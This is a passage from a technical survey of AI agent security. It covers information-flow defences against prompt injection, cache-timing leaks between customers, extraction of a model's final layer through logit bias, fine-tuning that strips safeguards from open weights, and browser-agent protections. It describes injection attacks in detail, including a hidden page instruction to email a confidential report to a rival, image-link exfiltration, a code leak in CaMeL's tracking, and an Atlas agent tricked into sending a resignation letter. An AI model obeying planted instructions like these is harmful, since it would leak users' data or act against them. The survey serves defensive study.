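Now suppose that at step 4 the model opens `PAGE` to look for the price itself. The conversation becomes untrusted. The model obeys the hidden instruction and requests an email to the rival firm containing `REPORT`. The policy engine makes two checks:

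| Rule | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted action | The conversation that produced the request is untrusted. | Fails |
| Permitted flow | The recipient is the rival firm, but only Maya and Tom may read `REPORT`. | Fails |

The software blocks the email and reports the policy violation to the model, which can then continue with Maya's request. The model can still email Tom, who is allowed to read the report, as long as the email contains no untrusted links. Rewording the hidden instruction wouldn't help the attacker, because the checks depend only on the labels and the recipient.

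But in the original plan, the quarantined model reads the report and the attacker's text together at step 4, so the attacker can make it add an image link to the summary whose address contains cost figures. If Tom's mail program loads the image, the figures reach the attacker, as in EchoLeak. The permitted-flow rule rejects emails with untrusted links, but under the tested policy an email needs to pass only one rule, and this email passes the trusted-action rule because the conversation is still trusted. A safer plan would use one call to extract the price from the page as a number and another to summarise the report.

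The email passes because Costa and colleagues relaxed the trusted-action rule in their tests so that it ignores the labels of the values passed to the tool. The relaxed rule would also allow the attack that swapped Bob's address for the attacker's. Costa and colleagues note that a policy can require the recipient to be trusted as well. That would stop the attack, but the agent could then no longer use an address it found in untrusted notes.

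### What the proofs cover

Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property than noninterference, called explicit secrecy. Take any sequence of steps the agent might follow, and let $g$ be the effect of those steps on the stored data. If two initial states $d_1$ and $d_2$ differ only in their secrets, they must still look the same to an outsider afterwards:

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

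Here $=_L$ means "equal in everything an outsider can see". The agent therefore can't copy a secret into anything public. But the secret may still affect which steps the agent takes. For example, if the agent books a large meeting room only when the report shows a loss, anyone who can see the room bookings may learn about the loss. The proof also doesn't cover side channels such as the timing of calls and the size of network messages.

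They chose the weaker property because noninterference would in effect bar the agent from any publicly visible action after it read a secret. Web browsers make a similar compromise. The proof treats the model as deterministic but does not depend on how well it resists attacks.

Secrets can also leak through mistakes in the tracking itself. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a leak in CaMeL that exploits branches the program doesn't take. In simplified form, the attacker's program looks like this:

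```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("attacker", "rich!")
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the program changes it in a branch that depends on a secret. When the balance is high, the program sets `tmp` to false and skips the line that changes `rich`. So `rich` keeps its public label and CaMeL allows the email, although the value of `rich` reveals whether the balance is above the threshold.

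They found a second leak in CaMeL's restart loop, which runs after a failure and does not track labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and the attacker can try again with a different question. Twenty attempts could identify one value among about a million ($2^{20}$).

FIDES's restricted answers raise a related problem. One untrusted yes-or-no answer gives an attacker one bit of influence over the agent, but ten allow up to 1,024 combinations, and the combined label still records only that each answer was a yes or no. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a particular run whether a value that passed this way was harmless. They also note that the FIDES tests didn't use the exception.

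Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which a program must explicitly mark when it upgrades untrusted data to trusted. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The proof also covers the interpreter that calls the model, so they verified the same software that runs. Like most such guarantees, it doesn't rule out a leak through whether a program finishes.

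*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* contains a machine-checked proof for a cruder rule: once the agent reads anything untrusted, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could exploit. This is enough for any plan, provided that each injection calls for a single tool call and that the points at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. The proof doesn't cover a model whose obedience depends on a secret it has read.

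### What the tests measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 36 attacker goals across four simulated settings. They paired each user task with every attack in the same setting, using planted instructions written by an attacker who knows the agent's tools. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With hidden variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, about the same as the 20 that succeeded against a defence that removes unneeded tools before the task starts. With the policy checks on, none succeeded.

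Under AgentDojo's scoring, three attacks succeeded against the full system. Costa and colleagues reduced this count to zero in a manual review, excluding calls that the policy had blocked, actions that it allowed, and attacks that only changed the agent's text. They had also marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result therefore shows that the system enforces correct labels, but not that a company would label its own data correctly.

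The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, using OpenAI's o1, the stronger of the two models tested.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or checks | 70 | 82 | 96 | 88 | 84 |
| One label for the whole conversation, with checks | 48 | 75 | 38 | 17 | 44 |
| FIDES, with checks | 65 | 68 | 56 | 54 | 61 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent was subject to the same checks. FIDES completed 23 points fewer than an unprotected agent. About 6 of those points come from hiding data and the rest from the checks. With GPT-4o the loss was larger, from 84% to 50%, partly because the model confused variable names.

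Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the policy exists to stop untrusted files from triggering payments. These tasks need a person's approval or a trusted file.

LLMbda's test was smaller, covering only AgentDojo's banking tasks. Its agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. The proof covers only what the labels and policies forbid, so the two successful attacks don't contradict it. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halves CaMeL's completion rate.

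Costa and colleagues didn't optimise FIDES for cost or report its cost. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) estimate that an average AgentDojo task with GPT-4o cost roughly 0.4 to 1.1 US cents with one label for the conversation, and 1.5 to 3.3 cents with FIDES. Most of the extra cost comes from the longer prompts and additional model calls that hidden variables require. They expect that developers could reduce it considerably, for example by training the model to handle variables instead of explaining them in every prompt.

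### Labels that spread

Labels only become stricter unless someone deliberately relaxes them, so in a long task a single confidential document can end up restricting almost everything the agent does. This problem is called label creep.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in multi-agent systems. They generated tasks of 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and gave each agent a permanent memory, so an agent that had handled sensitive data stayed marked as sensitive. They counted the calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had received some.

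The way the agents were connected affected how far labels spread. If all messages pass through one central agent, that agent soon becomes sensitive and spreads the label to the others. With five agents and four sensitive calls, this arrangement raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points compared with direct links between every pair of agents. But direct links are harder to monitor, since five agents have 10 possible links and 20 agents have 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread. No arrangement prevented label creep entirely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a way to relax labels. The simulation used no language model and didn't measure how many tasks would fail, so it is better evidence of which designs spread labels than of how much the spread would matter in practice.

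Designers can slow the spread of labels in several ways, including FIDES's hidden variables. Costa and colleagues also describe, but didn't use, a method that finds which parts of the input influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those parts alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much an output depends on each source, but an estimate can be wrong, so such labels would weaken the guarantee.

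A system can also make better use of its existing labels. Unlike the dual LLM design, *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a subagent keep its tools after reading untrusted data, and checks each tool call against the labels. For example, the subagent could still search a public website if that search is harmless no matter who prompted it.

### Fewer approvals

When a call breaks a rule, the software can ask the user whether to allow it instead of refusing. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this setup gives the fairest test of IFC, because the usual alternative is an agent that asks before every important action. They built Prudentia on top of FIDES and told its model about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. The table shows their AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs.

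| Agent | Tasks completed with any number of approvals | Tasks completed with none | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every important action | 72% | 35% | 52 |
| One label for the whole conversation | 72% | 43% | 40 |
| FIDES | 79% | 57% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 80% | 73% | 7 |

These results are good, and they partly address the objection that approvals tire users, since someone who sees seven requests is more likely to read them carefully than someone who sees 52. But Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only for completed tasks without attacks, and assumed that the user approves every legitimate call and rejects every malicious one. The experiment with 1,053 testers showed that real users do worse. Prudentia also cost more than FIDES with GPT-4o, at 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task.

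Part of Prudentia's improvement comes from asking users to endorse data instead of approving actions. Suppose an email contains a list of ten jobs for the agent. Ordinarily the user would have to approve each one, but with Prudentia the user can endorse the whole email as trusted, and the agent then does all ten without asking again. If the email also contains a hidden eleventh job, a user who endorses the email without noticing it has approved that job too. Endorsement therefore makes a single mistake more serious, which matters most for long documents that nobody reads closely.

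Kolluri and colleagues decided against including a similar request to make confidential data public, because whether someone may see a figure usually depends on the situation. Instead, Prudentia asks separately about each message that would share such data.

Prudentia was also tested on WASP, a benchmark of simulated websites, where attacks hijacked the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. No attack succeeded against Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. However, every user task was to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never needed to read the untrusted text.

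### Labels and tools in real products

The checks depend on accurate labels. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the tool that gives agents access to GitHub's code repositories. Text from a public repository is labeled public and untrusted, and text from a private one is labeled private and trusted. This stops an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants, in which a stranger posts a request on a public repository and the agent answers it with data from a private one. The attack fails because the agent can't post anything publicly after reading both.

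But a private repository may contain text from outside, such as a bug report that an employee copied from a customer's email. The system would label that text as trusted, and an instruction hidden in it could trigger actions that the policy should block. Labeling each passage by its origin would solve this, but employees rarely record where the text they paste came from.

Labels on email have a similar weakness. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. Leaving out a legitimate reader only causes unnecessary refusals, but including the wrong person lets data leak. They also suggest that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a prompt injection classifier passes it, but warn that this can weaken the guarantee. An attacker who fools the classifier gets a trusted label, so this approach reduces the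 threat without removing it.

Every tool also needs a policy and correct rules for labelling its results. With Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe the format of each tool's output, write a function that determines the output's labels, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests deriving safe defaults from the descriptions supplied with the tools, for instance by treating results from the open internet as untrusted. This is less work, but an error in a description can make the policy wrong too.

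Microsoft now ships FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Support for FIDES in GitHub's command-line coding assistant is still experimental and, according to Microsoft, covers only some tools. An attacker can get around the checks through any tool that can send data out and has no policy.

### Answers that are still wrong

FIDES doesn't stop an attacker from influencing the text of an answer. In Maya's case, the web page can contain a false steel price, or an instruction for the quarantined model to leave the worst cost overrun out of the summary. Tom is allowed to read the summary, so the policy engine lets the email through. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of an email that makes the agent write an empty summary.

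They reply that a company can require the text to be trusted as well, though this would rule out most summaries of email and web pages. The software can also show the reader that the text is untrusted, since the label stays attached to it. That warning would prompt Tom to check the steel price before he used it, but it would not reveal that a cost overrun was missing.

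## Hosting: shared services, exposed interfaces and released weights

Labels and fixed plans limit what an attacker can do through a model's output, but some attacks don't need the model to write anything harmful. Whether these attacks are possible depends mainly on who runs the model and where. One customer of a service may learn about another's prompt from how quickly an answer arrives, or use the model's scores to work out part of the model. Someone who holds the model's weights can retrain it.

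| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the prompts | Who shares the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's service | The provider | The customer and the provider | Other customers |
| An organisation's own server or device | The organisation | The organisation | Its own staff |
| Openly released weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs that copy | Whoever uses that copy |

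These arrangements overlap, because an organisation that runs a model on its own server usually downloads one with openly released weights. The organisation's prompts stay private, but everyone else who has the weights can change the model as they like.

### Why repeated text is faster

As a model processes a prompt, it computes numbers for each token, called keys and values, and uses them when processing later tokens. In the decoder-only models behind nearly all chatbots, these numbers depend only on the token and those before it. Two prompts that begin with the same 3,000 tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens. A service can store these numbers and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, instead of recomputing them, which is called prompt caching. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101*, caching starts automatically for prompts longer than 1,024 tokens.

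Caching shortens the time to the first token of the answer, often by enough for a customer to notice. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) sent one long prompt 25 times to an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Six replies took 32 to 39 milliseconds, and the other 19 took at least 76.

If all customers share one cache, a stranger can measure this difference in reply time too. Suppose a company asks a model about a draft merger agreement, and a rival has obtained a copy of the draft. The rival sends the first few pages with a different question at the end. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent the same pages, although it doesn't show who sent them or what they asked. No filter on the model's input or output would help, because neither contains anything suspicious.

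### An audit of 17 providers

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers for this leak in September and early October 2024, using one account as the victim and another as the attacker. To produce a cache hit, the victim sent a prompt, and the attacker then sent one with the same first 95% and a different ending. To produce a miss, the attacker sent a new prompt. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters, so there was almost no chance of matching anyone else's text. The researchers limited each answer to one token, so the total response time was the time to the first token. They collected 250 timings for hits and 250 for misses.

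If the two accounts don't share a cache, both sets of timings come from the same distribution. To check this, Gu and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Let $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ be the share of attempted hits that arrive within time $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ the same share for misses. The test measures the largest gap between them:

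$$D=\max_t\,\left[F_{\text{hit}}(t)-F_{\text{miss}}(t)\right]$$

For example, if 60% of attempted hits but only 10% of misses arrive within 100 milliseconds, the gap at that point is 0.5. The researchers reported caching only if the probability of a gap at least as large as the one they measured arising by chance was below $10^{-8}$. They lowered this threshold when they ran several tests on one service. The most expensive test cost less than $9.

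| Result | Providers |
|---|---|
| Cache shared by all customers | Azure and OpenAI (embedding models), Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity, Replicate |
| Cache shared only within an organisation | Anthropic, OpenAI (chat model) |
| No caching detected | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together |

Anthropic and OpenAI had already documented cache sharing within an organisation, so these results are a good check on the method. However, the audit can miss a cache. It found no timing difference for DeepSeek, which keeps a separate cache for each user and reports in its responses how many tokens came from it.

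A real attacker would have fewer timings to work with than the auditors, who had 250. From single timings, Gu and colleagues identified some cache hits with almost no false alarms but missed many others. For the OpenAI and Azure embedding models, the victim had to send the same prompt 25 times before the test detected anything, perhaps because the requests went to several servers with separate caches.

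The attack confirms a guess about a prompt, but reconstructing an unknown prompt is much harder. The attacker would have to guess it token by token, and Gu and colleagues couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because each guess puts the attacker's own text in the cache. Gu and colleagues think filling in the blanks of a known template may be easier.

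*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) cites three published reconstruction attacks with success rates of up to 100% against unprotected servers. Gu and colleagues consider one of them, EarlyBird, unlikely to work outside a laboratory. Its developers ran it without network delays, cleared the cache between measurements, and needed more than 200 measurements per token.

Gu and colleagues reported their results to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the researchers published, and its guide now says that only members of the same organisation can share a cache.

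### A separate cache for each customer

A service can prevent the leak by storing each customer's keys and values under that customer's identity, so that one customer's prompt never matches another's entry. This removes the threat, because an attacker can no longer use cache timings to learn about other customers' prompts.

As with database permissions, the identity has to come from the login, and each identity must belong to only one customer. A relay service that forwards many people's prompts through one account can undo this separation. *KeyPooling* (2026) investigates this problem. An app that serves the public through a single account has the same weakness. If an organisation shares one cache, an employee could also test whether the chief executive had sent a particular document. Gu and colleagues suggest that companies create separate organisations for groups of staff who shouldn't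 see each other's information.

Researchers disagree about how much separate caches reduce performance. Gu and colleagues expect the loss to be small, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. But users of the same product often do, because the developer puts the same instructions before every question. According to *Mirage* (2026), separate caches prevent the reuse between customers that caching was meant to provide.

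The overhead of separate caches therefore depends on how much text customers have in common. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) cites a test on a large Qwen model in which separate caches increased the time to the first token by 50.41%. SafeKV, which separates only the entries it classifies as sensitive, reduced the increase to 11.74%. It stopped a little over 94% of attacks on average, so it reduces the threat without removing it.

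Addagada proposes letting customers share cached results for the common beginning of their prompts and separating everything after it. The software mixes a secret specific to each customer into the cache labels, starting where the prompts diverge. Based on a simulation, Addagada estimates that this keeps 93% of the benefit of caching and leaves no timing signal between customers. This protection holds only if the shared beginning contains nothing private.

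A provider could also keep one shared cache and delay the fast replies until they look like slow ones. The provider would still save computing time, but customers would lose the faster answers. To hide the difference completely, the provider would have to make every cache hit as slow as the slowest misses. According to *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), providers can also limit how often a customer sends requests, but this only slows the attacker.

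Separate caches for each customer don't protect the provider's own secrets. The audit indicated that OpenAI's embedding model was decoder-only, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed, because the model reused the beginning of a prompt when the ending differed, and only decoder-only models can do that. A customer can discover this using only their own prompts. To prevent it, the provider would have to turn caching off or hide the time difference between cached and uncached responses.

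### Recovering part of a model from its scores

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could learn much more than a model's type through the public interface. The attack recovered the whole final layer of two OpenAI models.

Before choosing a token, a model condenses the prompt $p$ into a hidden vector $g(p)$ of $h$ numbers. The final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$ to produce a score, called a logit, for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

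$$z = W\,g(p)$$

The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In models of the time, its length $h$ was typically a few thousand, while GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

Suppose the hidden vector has only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the four tokens in the vocabulary have the scores $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $2a-b$. Someone who sees only the scores for many prompts can work out that any two scores determine the other two. Only two of the scores are independent, so the hidden vector has size $h=2$.

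With a real model, the attacker puts the scores for $n$ prompts into a matrix $Q$, with one column per prompt. If $H$ is the matrix of the hidden vectors, then $Q=WH$, so

$$\text{rank}(Q)\le h$$

The rank of $Q$, which is its number of independent columns, grows with each new prompt until it reaches $h$. Rounding errors make the exact rank useless, so Carlini and colleagues computed the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop in them. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with $h=2{,}048$, the drop came after the 2,047th value.

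The same calculation recovers the final layer $W$ only as $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown $h\times h$ matrix. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can determine $W$ exactly from the outputs, because a model with a different final layer and matching changes in its earlier layers would produce the same outputs.

### The interface features that made it practical

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned all the scores, but customers could recover them by combining two features of OpenAI's interface. It returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to any token's score. Developers use logit bias to control a model's output, for example by making certain words more likely.

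The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside the likeliest token, $R$. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities that the interface returns for one of the four tokens and for $R$, then

$$z_i-z_R = y_i-y_R-B$$

The attacker repeats this with the next four tokens until they have all the scores they need. OpenAI gave permission for the tests below and confirmed the sizes.

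| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues withheld the GPT-3.5 sizes at OpenAI's request. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

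The attack did little harm. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model. They considered the attack important because nobody had previously stolen precise information about a deployed model of this kind.

### What the providers changed

Google and OpenAI changed their interfaces by March 2024, mainly by limiting customers' ability to combine logit bias with log-probabilities. The accompanying post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says that this raises the cost of the attack considerably but doesn't make it impossible. With logit bias alone, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias required shows how far the token's score was below the top one.

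If the gap is at most $B$ and the attacker halves the range with each query, finding the gap to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(B/\varepsilon)$ queries, or 17 for a range of 100 and a precision of 0.001. A better method adjusts many tokens at once and needs 3.7 queries per score, still about 15 times the 0.25 needed when both features were available. Carlini and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that no method could need fewer than half as many queries as this one.

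*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen, 2026) shows that logit bias reveals slightly more than the differences between scores. The computer rounds each sum of a score and a bias, and the rounding depends on the size of the score, so an attacker can work out the actual scores. Subtracting the highest score from all the others before adding the bias stopped the leak in Chen's tests.

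Every version of the attack requires logit bias, so a provider can remove the threat by not offering that feature. Anthropic never offered it and wasn't vulnerable. Without logit bias, customers lose a way to control the output, but a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that control without allowing the attack.

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, report that most commercial providers have withdrawn logit bias, but show that the hidden size can still leak. Their attack, NightVision, needs only the log-probability of each token the model outputs. It uses strange prompts that make the next token almost random, and samples each prompt up to a million times, until most of the prompts have produced many of the same tokens. This gives the attacker a smaller table of scores for the rank calculation.

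NightVision is much less precise than the 2024 attack. On 32 open models, its estimates of the hidden size were off by 23% on average, and only four were exact. It doesn't recover any weights. It also costs 12 to 190 times as much. It typically uses about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million. Ellis and colleagues didn't test it on a commercial service.

Withholding all log-probabilities would stop NightVision, but it wouldn't keep a model's size completely secret. Ellis and colleagues describe another method that needs only the model's text output. The attacker asks the model obscure factual questions and estimates the number of weights from how many it answers correctly, since larger models memorise more facts.

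Hiding scores also does little to stop an imitator from training a copy on the model's answers. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, tried to transfer the mathematical ability of a Qwen3 model to another model. Training on the top few scores recovered 12% of the ability and training on all the scores recovered 56%, but training on text the model generated recovered 96%. For a provider that sells its model's abilities, this kind of copying is a bigger threat than the loss of one layer, and no restriction on scores removes it.

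### Released weights

Attackers don't need to extract an openly released model, because its weights are available to download. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, and can run it without any filters the developer supplied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, though many users lack the skill or motive to do so.

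A provider can fix a flaw for every customer by correcting it on its own servers, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. But a developer can't recall the copies of a released model, a point that *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) emphasises by quoting an earlier edition of the safety report. Someone who dislikes a safer new version can keep using the old one.

Developers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed such protections. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that "unlearning" methods, which try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, tend to hide it instead, and that as few as ten unrelated examples can break the best of these methods. Users can also restore erased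 knowledge by including it in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues propose filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and they present this as a safeguard that resists tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes their evidence. Two models can give the same answers but respond differently to further training, depending on how their weights represent the calculation. The paper changes this representation in an unfiltered model and easily reproduces the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues attributed to filtering.

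Even if the criticism is right, filtering may make a model less dangerous at release. But it can't guarantee that an attacker will need a lot of training to add the missing ability. None of these methods passes the test for removing a threat, because someone who holds the weights controls both the model and the software around it.

Keeping the weights on a server blocks this direct route, but providers often let customers fine-tune a hosted model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, as well as from the open Llama 2. The paper argues that restricting the release of weights therefore does not fix the more basic weakness.

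Hosting a model doesn't by itself stop customers from removing its safeguards through fine-tuning, but it leaves the model less exposed than releasing its weights. A provider can inspect a customer's training data, test the resulting model, filter its answers and close the account. These measures reduce the threat but don't remove it, since a customer may disguise harmful training data. If the provider doesn't offer fine-tuning, customers can't use it to remove the safeguards, but they also can't adapt the model to their own work. A provider can't apply any of these controls to a copy on someone else's computer.

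Stealing a model's weights can give an attacker the same freedom as a public release. A provider that never publishes its weights still has to protect them from intruders and dishonest staff, and it can't retrieve a stolen copy. If the provider fine-tuned the model on private records, the thief may be able to extract those too.

### The case for openness

Open weights let people outside the developer inspect a model, which matters for security research. Ye and colleagues could measure how an open model confuses the roles in its input because they had access to its internal activations. Carlini and colleagues first checked their attack on open models whose true sizes they knew, and Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision only on such models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most researchers couldn't afford to train a comparable model. The 2025 update to the safety report adds that developers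 of closed models often adopt safety methods from open ones.

Inspection also helps attackers, who can use an open model to look for weaknesses that similar closed models share. How far the benefits outweigh the risks depends largely on what the model can do once its safeguards are gone. The risk is much greater if the model can give expert help with a weapon than if it can only summarise documents. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that developers of increasingly capable open models invest in safeguards built into the weights, but describes the existing ones as early-stage.

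For many organisations, the main attraction of open weights is privacy. A hospital could summarise patients' notes on its own computers without sending them to another company.

### Moving to one's own hardware

If the hospital runs the model itself, it removes the threat of a model provider reading or losing its prompts, because the provider never receives them. This is a stronger guarantee than a provider's promise not to keep them, which the hospital can't easily check. It holds only if the local software doesn't send usage reports or error logs to its maker, pass difficult questions to an online model, or back up conversations to someone else's cloud.

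If the hospital moves to its own server, it also stops sharing a cache with other customers, so data cannot leak between them that way. But its staff may still share a cache. The attacks that Addagada cites worked on unprotected servers running vLLM and SGLang, two programs for self-hosting models. A receptionist might therefore be able to test whether a doctor had sent the model a particular patient's notes. The hospital can prevent this by giving each user a separate cache, though this makes the system somewhat slower.

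In return, the hospital takes over security work the provider used to do. It has to check that the model's file comes from a trustworthy source and contains no malware, because malware on the computer can read prompts and answers before they are encrypted. The hospital also has to install security updates for the model server and everything it depends on. A large provider may have a team for this, but a small clinic may leave a known flaw unpatched for months.

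Physical access becomes a threat too, because someone who steals a doctor's laptop also takes the model and any saved conversations. Disk encryption protects both if the laptop is off and the thief doesn't have the password, but not if the doctor is logged in when the laptop is stolen. Keeping the model on a server in a locked room protects the model file better, but staff then need a network connection to use it.

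Moving the assistant to the hospital's own server does not protect against planted instructions. If the assistant reads outside email, searches patient records and displays images from any address, it can leak those records just as Copilot could, and the hospital would have to find and fix the flaw itself.

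## Browser and coding agents: limits on general-purpose tools

Browser and coding agents are especially hard to protect from planted instructions, wherever the model runs. A browser agent reads pages that anyone can write, in a browser where the user may be logged in to email and a bank. A coding agent reads documentation and bug reports written by strangers, and can often open the developer's files and keys. Both can also send data out. Untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out make up the lethal trifecta, and removing any one of them would remove much of what people use these agents for.

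OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. A user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox contains a planted instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent reads the email while doing its task and sends the letter. OpenAI found this attack with a model it had trained to attack the agent, and used the attack to improve the defences. Barring the agent from reading or writing email would also have stopped the attack, but the agent could then no longer help with an inbox.

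The developers don't expect training to eliminate this weakness. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and writes that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Google calls it an open challenge and aims to make attacks difficult and costly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* states that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective". All three therefore also limit what their agents can access.

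### Google's design for Chrome

Browsers normally keep websites apart, so that code on one site can't read the user's data on another. An agent has to cross that boundary, for example to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a basket at a shop. An attacker who hijacks the agent could use it to copy data from any site where the user is logged in and send it to any other site.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's answer, which gives each task two lists of sites. The agent may read sites on the first list, and may read, click and type on sites on the second. In the full design, the browser doesn't show the agent content from any other site, including ads embedded in a permitted page. An instruction planted in the recipe then can't make the agent open the user's email, because the email site is on neither list.

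Browser code enforces the lists, but a separate model helps decide what goes on them. When the agent tries to open a new site, this model checks whether the site is relevant to the task. The model never sees web pages, so a page can't give it instructions directly. However, an attacker who controls the agent's output can propose sites that sound relevant. The lists therefore rule out harm only on sites that the model rejects.

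The lists also don't stop data from moving between sites within a task. If the user asks the agent to order groceries to the address in a recent email, the email site and the shop are both on the lists. An attacker could plant an instruction in a product review to make the agent post the email's contents as another review. Chrome should ask the user before the agent posts anything, but that depends partly on a model classifying the action as sensitive.

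Google added several other measures.

| Measure in Chrome | What enforces it | What it rules out | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of permitted sites | Code, after a model has judged relevance | Actions on unlisted sites | Detours that the model judges irrelevant |
| A check on web addresses the agent writes | Code | Invented addresses with private data inside them | Direct visits to addresses that aren't publicly known |
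| Confirmation before certain banking and medical sites | Code, then the user | Unapproved visits to the sites on Google's list | Uninterrupted work on those sites |
| No direct access to stored passwords | Code | Copying passwords out of the password manager | Signing in with them without a confirmation |
| Confirmation before purchases and messages | Code and models, then the user | Nothing for certain | Uninterrupted work |
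| User Alignment Critic | A model | Nothing for certain | Legitimate actions that it rejects |
| Detector for planted instructions | A model | Nothing for certain | Actions based on pages that it wrongly flags |

The User Alignment Critic is a second Gemini model that approves or rejects each action before the browser carries it out. It receives only the user's goal and a description of the action. Parker says the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design. Unlike them, the critic relies on a model's judgment, which can be wrong. An action can also fit the user's goal and still do harm. If someone asks for a T-shirt, buying one from a fraudulent seller looks much the same as buying from an honest seller.

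The check on web addresses protects best against theft because it prevents the agent from putting stolen text into an address, the method used in EchoLeak. An attacker might still learn something from which known pages the agent opens, as in the attack that spelled out private facts by following links.

Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent may act, so the separate read-only list was still a plan in December 2025. Parker explains that Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. Google also offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of the security boundaries.

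### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

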